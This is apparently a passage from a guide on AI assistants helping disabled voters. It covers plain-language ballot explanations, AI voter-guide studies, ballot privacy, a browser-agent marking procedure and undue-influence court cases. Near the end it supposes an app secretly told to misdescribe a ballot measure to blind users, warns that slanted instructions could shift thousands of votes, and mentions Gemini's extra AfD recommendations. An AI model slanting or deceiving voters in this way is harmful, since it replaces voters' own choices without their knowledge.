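This version leaves out counties, new tenants and the ban on future state limits. The assistant should tell the voter that this is the short version and offer the rest one piece at a time. Pictures need the same care as words, because a drawing of a worried family holding an eviction notice encourages a yes vote.

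Short sentences aren't enough if the voter doesn't know the background. *Explaining ballot questions in plain language* (Johnson, 2023) describes tests of a California voter guide in which people also needed context to understand the questions. In this example, the first line gives that context. An easy-read explanation may therefore be longer than a plain one, even though each sentence is shorter.

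The assistant should let users choose how complex an explanation is rather than deciding from a diagnosis. *Designing a personal voting guide* proposes letting users adjust a guide's complexity, and an assistant can do the same by offering a short version, a fuller one and the official text. When a person with dementia asks to hear an explanation again, the assistant should repeat it in the same words, since new wording can sound like new information.

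### Checking understanding without a quiz

Asking a voter "What does a yes vote do?" tests them, and they may fear losing the right to vote if they answer wrong. "Do you understand?" is gentler, but the assistant learns little from the answer because many people say yes to be polite.

The assistant can instead connect each result to a vote:

> If you want cities to be able to limit more rents, that's a yes vote. If you want to keep the state's current rules, that's a no vote. Would you like me to explain either one another way?

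The voter can compare this with what they want without having to answer anything. If they then say "no", the assistant can reply that a no vote keeps the state's current rules, and ask whether to go on or hear the measure again. It should do this after every choice, in the same tone, because restating the effect only when a choice seems surprising would show the voter which choice it expected.

Sometimes a voter's choice conflicts with what they have said they want. A man might say he wants his city to limit rents, then choose no on a measure that would let it do so. The assistant can point out once that a yes vote would allow those limits, and then accept his answer. He may have another reason for voting no, and he doesn't have to give it.

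### An AI voter guide in the 2024 election

The largest of these experiments with an AI voter guide covered whole ballots rather than single measures. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes a guide based on information from Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan election encyclopedia. The researchers tested it on 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas during the 2024 campaign. They preregistered the experiment, recording their plans before collecting the data. One group used the AI guide, and the other used whatever source of election information they preferred.

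People who used the guide reported a stronger intention to vote and less hostility toward supporters of the other party than the comparison group did. They also chose candidates who matched their policy preferences more closely. They rated the guide as accurate, trustworthy and unbiased. Stanford Impact Labs does not report the size of these effects.

The higher intention to vote is encouraging, but it may not have led more people to vote. Ash and colleagues surveyed participants after the election and found no significant effect on whether they said they had voted, and no clear effect on which way they voted. More than a third of the original participants didn't answer that last survey, so the researchers could have missed a modest effect.

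The two experiments also made different comparisons. In Ash and colleagues' experiment, both groups had the same official text, so the chatbot itself explains the better quiz scores. In the 2,474-person experiment, the guide's users got both a chatbot and Ballotpedia's information, so either could have produced the benefits. A well-designed web page with the same information might have done as well.

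The favorable ratings don't show that the guide was neutral, because a voter who receives the second Proposition 33 summary above could sincerely call it unbiased. *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026), a report on the experiment, stresses the need for transparency and independent evaluation. The researchers next plan to test VoteMate, a nonprofit's assistant that works alongside the voter's actual ballot, and to compare its accuracy and neutrality with those of leading AI models. VoteMate's chief executive is on the project team, so someone outside the team will need to repeat that comparison.

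## Marking, checking and returning the ballot

Voters with disabilities have up to six ways to cast a ballot, depending on where they live. The table compares what an AI assistant could do in each case, what the rules allow and who might find out how the person voted.

| Way of voting | What an AI assistant could do | What the rules allow | Who may learn the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballot marking device | Read the printed ballot aloud before the voter casts it | Depends on the state's rules on phones | Nobody, if enough other people use the device |
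| Human helper | Read the marked ballot aloud so the voter can check the helper's work | The same phone rules | The helper |
| Curbside voting | Read the ballot aloud in the car | Phone rules may apply in the car too | An official who sees the ballot while handling it |
| Paper absentee ballot | Read the ballot aloud and check the marks | Polling-place rules don't apply at home, but some states restrict photographs of marked ballots | Anyone who marks the ballot, and the AI company if it receives a photograph |
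| Electronic delivery | Select the voter's choices on the web page | Voters may use their own access technology, but no rule appears to mention browser agents | The AI company, and anyone who handles the printout |
| Electronic return | Select the choices and send the ballot | Only some states, for limited groups of voters | The AI company, and election staff who print the ballot |

### Voting at a polling place

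A ballot marking device already does most of what a blind voter might want from an AI assistant. *The Blind Voter's Guide to Voting*, from the National Federation of the Blind, explains that the device reads the ballot through headphones in a recorded or synthetic voice and the voter makes choices on a keypad. Georgia's devices also work with paddles or a sip-and-puff switch, which responds to the voter's breath. According to the Georgia Secretary of State, voters can hide the screen while they listen.

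But the device isn't always ready. Women's eNews cites a survey by the federation in which 29.6% of blind voters said poll workers had trouble setting up the device in 2024, up from 24% in 2020. About one in seven of those who used a device found it wasn't running when they arrived. Neva Fairchild, a blind voter in Texas, now votes early to avoid these delays.

The printed ballot can also identify the voter. The National Federation of the Blind's *Frequently Asked Questions for the Americans with Disabilities Voting Rights Act* says that these devices often print ballots of a different size or shape from the standard ones. If only one person at a polling place uses the device, anyone who handles the ballots can tell which is theirs. In Maryland, the Montgomery County Board of Elections tells poll workers to make sure at least ten voters use the device each day, and to direct people to it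 if fewer than ten have done so by 1 p.m. The Georgia State Election Board's *Rule 183-1-11-.01 Ballot Secrecy*, proposed in the summer of 2026, would make device ballots look similar to hand-marked ones where feasible.

A human helper learns how the person voted. In England, other people may learn it too if the voter asks the official in charge of the polling station to mark the ballot. The Electoral Commission's *Handbook for polling station staff* (2026) tells that official to invite any candidates or party agents present to listen and watch, so they can confirm that the mark matches the voter's wishes. A voter who brings a companion to help instead reveals the vote only to that companion.

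The Texas Secretary of State's *Election Advisory No. 2025-15* (2025) says a voter qualifies for curbside voting if they can't enter the polling place without personal assistance or likely harm to their health. The voter's car then serves as the voting station. English officials can also take a ballot outside, but they have to carry the folded paper back to the ballot box, which stays indoors.

### Phones and camera glasses

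Chris Harvey, then Georgia's elections director, said he hadn't known that reading a paper ballot was a problem until people in Augusta showed him how they used their phones, according to the Georgia Secretary of State's *Secretary of State's Office Opens Its Doors to Accessibility Community*. Georgia later allowed voters to read the ballot with a phone app.

Texas is much stricter. Phones must be "put away and out of sight" in the voting room, according to the Texas Secretary of State's *Activities in the Vicinity of the Polling Place* (2025), and nobody may record sound or images within 100 feet of a voting station. Because a curbside voter's car counts as a voting station, the ban on recording probably applies in the car too. An election judge, the official in charge of the polling place, can let a voter with a disability use an app, but doesn't have to. The voter should call the election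 office beforehand and ask for written permission.

Maryland's rules are harder to interpret. Montgomery County lets voters use a phone in the voting room to translate, show ID, review election information before marking the ballot, or photograph their own marked ballot for personal use. The list doesn't include using a phone to read a ballot aloud. A blind voter could argue that photographing their own ballot to hear it read is personal use, but that argument is weaker if the app sends the photograph to a company.

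Britain is more permissive. The Electoral Commission tells staff in its handbook that voters with sight loss may use text-to-speech apps or pocket video magnifiers in the booth. The Royal National Institute of Blind People (RNIB), a charity, adds in *Voting and elections* that the guidance covers apps such as Seeing AI, which uses AI to read printed text. In earlier advice, RNIB warned that each local election chief could still refuse.

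Some local instructions remain confusing. Lichfield District Council's *Asking for help* allows voters to use text-to-speech apps but not to take photographs in the polling station. Some apps read continuously from the camera without saving a picture, while others need a photograph first, so voters should find out which kind they have before polling day.

Camera glasses can read print without the wearer holding a phone, and Meta gives a free pair to every blind veteran in the United States, according to The Next Web's *Smart glasses are having a privacy reckoning*. Camera glasses look like ordinary glasses, so poll workers may not notice them or may suspect the wearer of secretly filming other voters. The Texas rules don't mention camera glasses, but they cover any device that can record sound or images. A voter whose camera glasses have prescription lenses should also bring an ordinary pair.

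Allowing voters to use their phones doesn't replace accessible equipment. *Assistive Technology in the Polling Place* (Quesenbery and Sutton, 2016) explains that, under federal guidelines, voting systems generally must not require voters to bring their own special technology. An election office therefore can't leave its ballot marking device in storage on the grounds that most blind people now own phones.

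### Marking a paper ballot at home

Phones are easier to use at home, but a blind voter still has to put the mark in the right place. In Britain, voters can use a plastic template that sticks to the ballot and has a numbered flap over each box. The voter learns the order of the candidates, lifts the flap for their choice and marks the box underneath. RNIB says postal voters can request a template too.

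An AI assistant would work well with the template. It could read the names on the unmarked ballot to the voter, who could then mark a choice without the assistant seeing it. But the template has to fit the ballot, which is harder with an American ballot that has dozens of contests on both sides.

The National Federation of the Blind says federal appeals court rulings from 2016 and 2017 require states to let blind voters mark absentee ballots privately and independently. Many states do this by delivering ballots electronically. Marsha Bukala, a Florida voter with low vision, told Women's eNews that she calls this "semi-accessible voting" because she still needs a printer.

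### Who learns the vote

A photograph of a marked ballot shows every vote on it, while a blank ballot shows little about the voter except roughly where they live and, in some primaries, their party.

Most AI assistants run on a company's servers, so sending the photograph gives the company a record of the vote, usually in an account with the voter's name or email address. Its staff or contractors may see the image. The Next Web mentions a 2026 report that contractors had reviewed clips used to train Meta's AI, including some of private moments. Anyone who can open the account, such as a relative who shares the tablet or an employer if it's a work account, may also find the conversation later.

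The Georgia State Election Board requires any image of the ballot to be deleted immediately. It is hard to comply fully after sharing a photograph of the ballot with an AI assistant, because even if the voter deletes it from the phone, copies may remain in the conversation, an online photo backup or the company's systems.

Some settings reduce the risk. Before photographing a marked ballot, the voter can:

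- open a temporary chat, if the app offers one;
- turn off memory and the use of conversations for training;
- turn off automatic photo backup.

Afterward, the voter should delete the conversation and the photograph, including the copy in the phone's recently deleted folder. These steps can limit how long the record exists and who sees it, but the company still receives the image.

An app that recognizes text on the phone itself can avoid sending the photograph anywhere. To test an app, the voter can switch on airplane mode, make sure Wi-Fi is off and try it on an ordinary letter. If it still works, it doesn't need a server to read text. The app could still upload the photograph later, so the voter should check its privacy settings and keep the phone offline until they've deleted the photograph.

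Apps that only read text can't check every kind of ballot. A hand-marked ballot lists every candidate, so these apps can't tell which oval the voter marked. Many ballot marking devices print only the chosen names, which the apps can read. But if the scanner counts a barcode instead of the words, the apps can't confirm that the barcode matches the printed names.

A blind voter with a hand-marked ballot may therefore have to choose between showing it to someone they trust and sending an image of it to a company. Both would learn the vote, but the company might also keep a searchable copy of the ballot.

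### Letting a browser agent mark an online ballot

A browser agent could help people mark an electronically delivered ballot if they can't use a keyboard or if they get lost on a long web page. Anyone who can manage with a screen reader should use one instead, because they can then mark the ballot without sharing their choices with an AI company.

No published procedure appears to cover browser agents and ballots. A safe one would apply the rules for neutral help to each contest:

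1. **Start on the official site.** The voter opens the election office's page and signs in. The agent explains that its maker may receive whatever is on the screen, and closes or ignores other pages so that nothing on them can affect the ballot.
2. **Take one contest at a time.** The agent reads the title, the number of votes allowed and every option in ballot order. It then waits for a choice.
3. **Mark only what the voter names.** If the voter says "Johnson" and there are two Johnsons, the agent asks which one. For a write-in candidate, it confirms the spelling.
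4. **Read the result from the page.** The agent checks which option the page now shows as selected, because the click may have missed or landed on the next name.
5. **Leave blanks alone.** A voter may skip any contest for any reason, so the agent never fills one in.
6. **Review the finished ballot.** The agent reads back every contest, including the blank ones, from the final page or the file that the voter will print.
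7. **Let the voter finish.** As with a registration form, the voter presses the final button or gives a clear yes.

After each choice, the agent could say:

> For county commissioner, the page shows Denise Kim selected. You can choose one person in this contest, and you've chosen one. Is that right?

At the end, it should mention blanks without suggesting that they're mistakes:

> You've voted in 27 of 30 contests. County coroner, water board and Question 4 are blank. You can leave them blank or go back to any of them. Would you like to hear the whole ballot now?

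Some voters will ask the agent to "vote for all the Democrats" to save time. That is a valid instruction, but the agent should still name the candidate it finds in each contest and get the voter's agreement before marking the ballot. It should leave nonpartisan contests and ballot measures blank until the voter makes a choice. If the website logs the voter out partway through, the agent should go through the earlier choices with the voter again instead of re-entering them without asking.

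### Why every ballot needs a second check

Small error rates add up on a long ballot. Suppose an assistant marks each contest correctly 99.5% of the time and a ballot has 30 contests. If errors in different contests are independent, the chance that the whole ballot is correct is:

0.995³⁰ ≈ 0.86

About 14 voters in 100 would have at least one wrong vote. Now suppose a second check catches and corrects nine errors in ten. The error rate per contest falls from 0.5% to 0.05%, and the chance of a fully correct ballot rises to:

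0.9995³⁰ ≈ 0.985

All these figures are hypothetical, because nobody appears to have measured how accurately AI assistants mark real ballots. The calculation also assumes the second check is good at finding the first one's mistakes. If the same assistant does both, it may misread a name the same way twice. A check that caught only half the errors would leave about 93% of ballots fully correct.

People also check their ballots poorly unless somebody prompts them. For *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?*, Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues set up mock polling places in two libraries in Ann Arbor, Michigan. They told 241 participants that they were testing a new type of voting machine. Each person voted on a touch screen, which showed their choices correctly on a final review page. The machine then printed a paper ballot with one contest changed.

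Without prompting, only 40% of participants looked over the printed ballot, and 6.6% told a poll worker that something was wrong. When poll workers reminded people to check it after it had printed, 14% reported the error on average. The reporting rate rose to 73% when people also had a written list of candidates to vote for and followed it.

Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore (2020) ran a similar experiment with 108 people and concluded that most voters can check a printed ballot accurately but don't. *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?* supports the finding that voters can check accurately. Its participants had to compare the printed ballot with the list they had used to vote, and they made only four mistakes in 1,440 contests.

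In the 30-contest example, a check that caught 6.6% of errors would raise the share of fully correct ballots only from 86% to 87%, while one that caught 73% would raise it to 96%. These experiments tested people reading print, so the rates could be quite different for blind voters using audio or people with memory difficulties.

The best precaution is to make a list of choices before voting and compare the finished ballot with it. The list can be in large print or braille, and Texas and Montgomery County let voters bring written material into the voting area. If an assistant reads the marked ballot aloud, the voter shouldn't give it the list first, because it may then report the name on the list even if the mark is next to another one.

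The assistant should also compare the ballot's contests with those on the official sample ballot. Appel's *Why voters should mark ballots by hand* describes research suggesting that most voters don't notice when a contest is missing, even if they look at a blank copy of their ballot right after voting.

Appel concludes that voters should mark paper ballots with a pen, because a hacked ballot marking device could print the wrong vote and few people would notice. Bernhard and colleagues also prefer hand-marked ballots until research shows that voters reliably check printed ones in real elections. The National Federation of the Blind wants ballot marking devices to be the standard method, with paper ballots available on request, because widespread use of the devices would hide which ballots belong to blind voters.

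Both sides have identified a real problem. A hacker could change more votes if more people used the devices, but a disabled person's ballot is easier to identify when few people use them. Devices that print ballots resembling hand-marked ones, as Georgia has proposed, would protect secrecy without requiring everyone to use a device.

### The dispute over electronic return

Even when a ballot is delivered electronically, someone who can't use their hands needs a helper to print and mail it, and the helper may see the vote. Disability advocates therefore want people who can't handle paper to be able to return their ballots electronically.

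Hausmann (2026), in *Is the future of voting electronic?*, counts 32 states that let certain voters use some form of electronic ballot return, though far fewer let voters with disabilities return a ballot over the internet in 2024. The National Federation of the Blind notes that overseas voters have used electronic return since 2008. It also cites cases in Massachusetts in 2020 and North Carolina in 2021, which found that states offering electronic return to military and overseas voters must also offer it to people who can't read print. The Arizona Senate bill *visually impaired voters; access procedures* (2026) would make the same change in that state.

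Alexia Kemerling of the American Association of People with Disabilities told Hausmann that a voting system can be both secure and fully accessible, and argued that an election isn't secure if it shuts people out.

Barbara Simons, a computer scientist who has advised the Election Assistance Commission, supports sending ballots to voters electronically but opposes returning them that way. Her main objection is that ballots are secret, so election officials can't show voters how their votes were recorded without linking votes to names. A bank customer can find a false payment on a statement and report it, but if malicious software changes a ballot before it reaches the election office, the office may print and count a false vote without anyone knowing. Simons wants paper ballots that voters mark themselves, secure handling and audits after the count.

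The Arizona bill would require a free way for voters to confirm that their ballot had arrived. Voters could use it to learn that their ballot was missing, but not that somebody had altered it.

When floods washed out roads in San Juan County during the November 2026 midterms, Utah let affected voters return their ballots through an online system it already had for overseas voters and people with disabilities, and 244 did. This shows that the state could extend electronic return quickly in an emergency. The lieutenant governor's office told Hausmann that it knew of no security problems, but that is weak evidence that the system was secure, because a successful attack might have gone unnoticed.

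The case for electronic return is strongest for people who can't handle paper at all, and much weaker for those who could print and mail a ballot without help. A paper record protects voters who can check it, but a voter who can't see or hold the sheet has to trust someone else to check it. Without electronic return, that voter must reveal their vote to a helper, travel to a polling place or not vote. Limiting electronic return to people who can't handle paper also limits how many votes an attacker could change, although a few hundred votes can still decide a local race.

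Using a browser agent with electronic return adds another risk, because the agent could make a mistake and the voter would have no paper ballot to check. Before sending the ballot, the voter should check the final page with a screen reader or a trusted helper. If neither is possible, a ballot marking device or curbside voting is safer, provided the voter can get to the polling place.

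## How absentee voters have been unduly influenced

Undue influence is pressure or abuse of trust that replaces the voter's own choice with someone else's. Absentee voters are more exposed to it than people at a polling place, because no official is in the room when they mark their ballots. Courts have thrown out several elections because of how absentee voters were treated. In most of these cases campaign workers also forged ballots or handled them illegally, so it is hard to tell how many voters gave up their own choice under pressure.

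### From wills to votes

The doctrine of undue influence comes from disputes over wills, gifts and contracts. A daughter who challenges her mother's will on this ground usually tries to show that her mother trusted or depended on someone, that this person had the opportunity to influence her, and that the will doesn't reflect what her mother wanted. If a nephew moved in, turned visitors away, drove the mother to a new lawyer and then inherited the house, a court would have good reason to ask whose idea the will was.

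In *Islam v Islam*, a 2024 English case published by BAILII, Mr Justice Rajah explained that persuasion becomes undue influence only when it is no longer fair to treat a person's act as an expression of their free will.

English courts presume undue influence over a lifetime gift if the giver placed trust and confidence in the recipient and the gift is hard to explain any other way. Someone challenging a will has to prove undue influence. WTLR's *Nemazee v Nemazee* (2020) reports the case of Nazrene Nemazee, who made four important transactions on one day at 95. The judge dismissed the claim of undue influence because the facts didn't show a relationship of trust and there were other explanations for what she had signed.

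The content of a vote gives a court much less evidence of undue influence than the content of a will. A will that leaves everything to a nephew may look odd, but a vote for the mayor looks like thousands of others, and the secret ballot usually hides it. Election courts therefore rely mainly on evidence of how somebody obtained the vote.

### When advice becomes pressure

Britain's Representation of the People Act 1983 made undue influence an election offence. Its original wording covered force, threats of "temporal or spiritual injury", and any "fraudulent device or contrivance" used to sway a voter. The High Court's *Erlam & Ors v Rahman & Anor* (2015) distinguishes duress, which uses physical means, from undue influence in the strict sense. Undue influence in this sense occurs when someone the voter sees as an authority overpowers the voter's mind through moral or religious pressure or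 deception.

Judges worked out the limits on influencing voters in Irish cases about priests. An 1870 ruling allowed a priest to advise and entreat voters and to "throw the whole weight of his character into the scale". He could not threaten them with punishment, in this life or the next, or call a vote for a particular candidate a sin. In 1892 the Bishop of Meath had a letter read in his churches warning that nobody well informed could stay a Catholic while supporting the movement of Charles Stewart Parnell, the Irish nationalist leader. Courts set aside two elections as a result.

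The Irish judges also considered the voters themselves, many of whom had little schooling and were used to obeying their clergy. Richard Mawrey, the commissioner who decided the 2015 case, agreed that the character of the person under pressure is the key to whether influence has occurred. A remark that is harmless to one voter can therefore overwhelm another. A voter can dismiss "You'd be silly to vote for him" more easily when it comes from a stranger at a bus stop than from the aide who will help the voter into bed that night.

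### Tower Hamlets: a letter from religious leaders

Mawrey's case concerned the 2014 election for mayor of Tower Hamlets, a London borough where about 35% of residents were Muslim. Lutfur Rahman won by 3,252 votes. During the campaign, 101 imams and religious teachers had signed a letter to the press. Four local voters went to court, alleging among other things that Rahman's side had convinced Muslims they had a religious duty to vote for him.

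The letter was public, so its wording wasn't in dispute, whereas the wording of a conversation in someone's home would be. The petitioners had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that Rahman or his agents had committed a corrupt or illegal practice, but they didn't have to prove that it had changed the result. As Mawrey noted, one bogus vote arranged by the winner is enough to void an election won by 20,000 votes.

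The judge found most of the allegations proved, according to the New Law Journal's *Elections* (2015). One of his findings was undue spiritual influence, which gave the UK Human Rights Blog's *Spiritual Injury voids Mayor's Election* (2015) its title. He declared the election void and barred Rahman from standing in the rerun.

Mawrey rejected some weaker claims before he reached the facts. He wasn't satisfied that voters going into polling booths together could amount to undue influence. He also found the evidence that campaigners had passed Rahman off as the Labour Party's candidate "much too flimsy".

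Of the four court cases here, this is the clearest example of influence on the voter's choice itself, although it isn't an absentee case, because the voters affected by the letter still marked their own ballots. Such rulings are very rare. Law & Religion UK's *"Spiritual influence" and the law* (2015) quotes an earlier text that found no recent reported case and called for the law to be clarified. Parliament rewrote the offence in the Elections Act 2022, and it now refers to "undue spiritual pressure" and to deceiving people about how an election is run.

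### Philadelphia: "a new way to vote"

In November 1993, control of Pennsylvania's State Senate depended on a Philadelphia race between Bruce Marks, a Republican, and William Stinson, a Democrat. Marks led by 564 votes on the voting machines. But Stinson won 79% of the absentee votes cast for the two men, and the county elections board declared him the winner by 461 votes.

In *Marks v. Stinson* (1994), Judge Newcomer of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania found that Stinson's campaign workers had told people in Latino and African American neighborhoods that there was a "new way to vote" from home. At the time, voters could use an absentee ballot only if they would be away from the county or were physically unable to reach the polls. The campaign paid the workers $1 for each application or ballot. The election board was supposed to send ballots only to voters,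 but two of its three members let the campaign collect them in bulk.

The workers then took the ballots to voters' homes and back to the board. In some homes they told the voter which places to mark. They filled in ballots for other voters and forged still others. Peter Medina, a local party official who collected ballots, testified that most of the voters he visited didn't know they had signed an application.

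William Jones, who checked applications for the campaign, helped expose the scheme. He had complained to Stinson that canvassers were obtaining applications improperly. He resigned because he feared becoming the "fall guy", and later testified. More than 30 voters also gave evidence. Some said they didn't want their votes to count because of how the workers had obtained them. Others had received illegal help but said they had voted just as they would have at the polls.

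At this early stage, Marks had to show that he would probably win his lawsuit and would suffer harm that money couldn't repair. In February 1994 Newcomer removed Stinson from office and ordered the board to count only the machine votes. His order would have discarded every absentee ballot, including those of disabled people who had voted lawfully. A federal court set the order aside in March and gave Marks the chance to prove that enough of the ballots were illegal, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Marks hopes for clearcut win* (1994). Newcomer ruled for him again. In August the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld that decision in *Marks v. Stinson* (1994), and one of its judges wrote that "the election was stolen".

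### East Chicago: uninvited assistance

The 2003 Democratic primary for mayor of East Chicago, Indiana, was similar. George Pabey beat the incumbent, Robert Pastrick, by 199 votes at the polls but lost by 278 once officials added the absentee ballots. In *Pabey v. Pastrick* (2004), the Indiana Supreme Court quoted the trial judge's finding of a "predatory pattern" aimed at first-time voters, the poor, people with limited English and "the infirm".

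Pastrick's supporters filled in absentee ballot applications for people to sign. They told applicants to call when the ballot arrived, then went to the voter's home to "assist" with it, although the law didn't authorize them to. Some stayed while the voter marked the ballot, and some carried ballots away. Supporters also used cash to encourage absentee voting, mostly by paying voters to stand outside the polls on Election Day.

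Pabey's lawyers and amateur investigators uncovered the scheme by going through election documents and visiting housing projects to find absentee voters. Many of these voters were reluctant to talk because the scheme had led them to break the law too. Several of Pastrick's supporters tried to influence or prevent testimony, and one witness was told to "feign a lack of knowledge". Still, 165 witnesses testified at the trial in eight and a half days.

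The trial judge could identify only 155 invalid votes, 123 fewer than Pastrick's margin, and reluctantly let the result stand. The state Supreme Court reversed his decision and ordered a new election. It held that a challenger doesn't have to trace enough bad votes to cover the margin if two things are proved:

- somebody deliberately did things that they knew, or should have known, would make it impossible to determine who received the most legal votes;
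- those acts profoundly undermined the integrity of the election and the trustworthiness of its result.

The court reasoned that a scheme like this could lead some people to vote "in disregard of their own preferences" and others to vote who would otherwise not have voted. Individual proof would show only a small part of the damage. The court also warned that judges should order new elections only in "rare and exceptional cases".

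### Bridgeport: ballots in drop boxes

The ruling on the 2023 Democratic primary for mayor of Bridgeport, Connecticut, concerned who had handled the ballots. The incumbent, Joe Ganim, beat John Gomes by 251 votes. A video then surfaced that appeared to show Wanda Geter-Pataky, a local party official, putting several absentee ballots into a drop box.

Gomes's lawyer pointed out that voters had returned as many as 1,253 ballots through the drop boxes, but 2,100 hours of video showed only about 420 people using them, CT Mirror reported. The gap alone didn't prove wrongdoing, because some people could lawfully have carried more than one ballot. According to The New York Sun's *Democratic Primary Set for Court-Ordered Redo at Bridgeport, Connecticut*, a voter there may name a caregiver, a relative or certain officials to deposit the ballot.

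Geter-Pataky refused to answer questions 71 times, citing her right not to incriminate herself. Judge William Clark treated her silence as evidence against Ganim's side, as the rules allow in a civil case. The city argued that the result should stand because no voters had testified. Clark replied that this would mean ignoring "significant mishandling of ballots by partisans", NTD reported. He found that so many ballots had been improperly handled that the result was impossible to determine, and ordered a new primary.

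For the rerun, officials used new ballots with new serial numbers and stamped each one that came from a drop box, according to the State of Connecticut. These measures make a ballot easier to trace, but they can't show what somebody said to the voter before the envelope was sealed.

Geter-Pataky and Alfredo Castillo, a city councilman, rejected plea offers in August 2026 and chose jury trials (Brown, 2026, *Wanda Geter-Pataky, Alfredo Castillo opt for jury trials in ballot cases*). A separate Connecticut case is closer to undue influence. Prosecutors allege that Dennis Bradley, a former state senator, pressured a voter to choose his brother for probate judge, according to Law360's *Ex-Conn. Lawmaker Says Jury Pool Flooded With Bad Press*. A jury has not yet heard that allegation.

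### Influence on the choice and control of the ballot

The table separates undue influence from the misuse of stolen ballots. When a worker fills in a stolen ballot, the voter never makes a choice that could be influenced.

| Election | Influence on the voter's choice | Control of the ballot | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia, 1993 | Workers told voters where to mark | Workers carried, filled in and forged ballots | Court removed the declared winner, and his rival took the seat |
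| East Chicago, 2003 | Supporters "assisted" uninvited, stayed while people voted and used cash | Supporters held blank and completed ballots | New primary |
| Tower Hamlets, 2014 | Religious leaders' letter | Petitioners also alleged false and illegal votes | Election void, winner barred from the rerun |
| Bridgeport, 2023 | No finding | Party activists put other people's ballots in drop boxes | New primary |

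In 2018, paid workers in North Carolina's Ninth Congressional District collected absentee ballots, and one later admitted filling in contests that voters had left blank. The state elections board refused to certify the result and ordered a new election.

Control of the ballot is much easier to prove than influence, because it leaves evidence such as video, envelopes and signatures. The two also need different remedies. A rule about who may carry a ballot would have stopped most of what happened in Bridgeport, but it wouldn't stop a son from sitting beside his mother and telling her whom to vote for. Rules on neutral help address that kind of influence, and they are the rules that matter most for an AI assistant.

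### Care homes

A care-home resident may depend on one staff member for every step of absentee voting. *Assistance for Voters with Disabilities*, Disability Rights NC's guide to North Carolina's rules since the 2022 ruling, gives the example of a nursing-home resident with Parkinson's disease whose hands shake. She may choose staff to help her request the ballot, complete it, have it witnessed and return it. An aide who does all of this has the resident's trust, spends time alone with her and controls the ballot.

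Staff can also affect the vote without discussing politics, by deciding whom to help. An activities director who offers ballots only to residents who seem alert excludes the others. Nobody appears to have measured how often care-home staff influence residents' votes, and none of the four court cases dealt mainly with a care home. The guide sets out the legal protections, including bans on exploiting residents and on revealing how they voted, but these don't show how often people break them.

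Supervised voting is the main alternative to relying on staff. In North Carolina, county election boards can send a Multipartisan Assistance Team to help care facility residents vote. Team members from different parties can watch one another, as New York's paired inspectors do. A team is a good safeguard while a resident marks the ballot, but an aide is there all month and could influence the resident when the team is absent.

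A team also can't help residents who don't know about the visit, so the home should announce the date to everyone and let residents or their families contact the county directly. Residents should still be free to choose a relative or a trusted aide to help them instead.

### How common proven cases are

Proven cases of undue influence are rare. The New York Sun cites an Associated Press review that found fewer than 500 fraudulent votes in states whose 2020 results Donald Trump disputed. The review covered fraud in general, so undue influence could account for only part of that number. In Britain, Mawrey noted that cases of spiritual influence had been very rare since 1900 and intimidation cases relatively rare.

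These counts probably miss much undue influence. A mother who gives in to her son is unlikely to report him, and may not see what he did as wrong. Courts also tend to hear about absentee voting from candidates who narrowly lost. Marks, Pabey and Gomes all trailed by fewer than 500 votes, and each had lawyers and a strong reason to investigate. Pressure within one family, or in an election that wasn't close, would rarely be discovered.

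Even a well-supported challenge can fail. Ganim had also won Bridgeport's 2019 primary by only about 300 votes, and the courts refused to order a new one. The evidence indicates that large schemes are uncommon, but it can't show how often a relative or caregiver quietly replaces a single voter's choice.

### Warning signs and AI assistants

The cases share several warning signs. Some apply to AI assistants with little change, while others describe how every assistant normally works.

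| Warning sign | Does it carry over to an AI assistant? |
|---|---|
| A helper arrives uninvited | Yes, if the assistant brings up an election unprompted or an app sends unrequested advice on how to vote |
| The voter is alone with the helper | Only partly, because most conversations with an assistant are private |
| The helper offers choices when the voter wanted help with reading or paperwork | Yes, fully |
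| The helper keeps or carries the ballot | Not for paper, but a browser agent can control an online ballot until the voter submits it |
| One helper serves many voters | Not as a sign of abuse, because every popular assistant does this |

The third sign is the most useful for developers. If a voter asks an assistant to read a ballot aloud and it also says which candidate is "the strong choice on schools," the voter has received the same unwanted help as a Philadelphia voter whose visitor pointed to a box on the ballot.

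Because one assistant serves so many voters, even a small slant can matter. If a million people asked an assistant about a contest and a slanted answer changed the vote of one in 200, that would be 5,000 votes, more than ten times Stinson's margin. Producing such a slant might take only a few changed lines in the assistant's instructions, whereas Stinson's campaign needed canvassers, money and cooperative officials to collect about a thousand applications in the neighborhoods it targeted.

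All those people were also potential witnesses. Jones saw the applications, Medina saw the boxes of ballots, and voters remembered who had come to the door. An assistant's users may never learn that its answers were slanted, because each sees only one conversation and has nothing to compare it with. If the slant came from training, insiders may not know about it either.

A saved conversation could be better evidence than a witness's memory, since it preserves the exact words. But a voter who follows the advice to delete a conversation about a marked ballot also deletes that evidence. Developers can keep dated copies of the assistant's instructions and a record of which model version was running, so that investigators can later ask that version the same questions using invented voters. They shouldn't keep everyone's votes for this purpose.

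An assistant may also notice warning signs in what a user says about other people. Someone might write, "My nephew took my ballot and says he'll fill it in for me." The assistant shouldn't accuse the nephew, who may only be trying to help. It could reply:

> The choices on your ballot are yours. If you want help, you can ask someone you trust, and they should mark only what you tell them to. If you want your ballot back and can't get it, the election office can explain what to do and whether you can get a new one. Would you like their phone number?

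### Whether persuasion could meet the legal test

An assistant that openly recommends a candidate almost certainly doesn't exert undue influence in the legal sense. The 1870 ruling allowed even a priest to explain why one candidate was better and urge people to vote for him. A voter can still ignore an AI assistant's opinion, and advice isn't pressure just because it is wrong or one-sided.

The argument is stronger when the voter depends on the assistant and somebody uses that dependence to deceive them. For example, a company might secretly instruct its reading app to misdescribe a ballot measure to blind users. Users who trust the app could then vote for something they oppose. Their vote wouldn't really be their own choice, even though nobody had threatened them. Mawrey's description of undue influence included deception by someone the voter sees as an authority, and the old British offence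 covered fraudulent devices.

A prosecutor would still face serious obstacles. The 2022 British wording covers deception about the administration of an election, such as a false deadline, but probably not a slanted account of a measure. The offence also requires a person who intends to affect the vote, so it wouldn't cover unintended bias, and Gemini's extra recommendations of the AfD may have come only from such bias.

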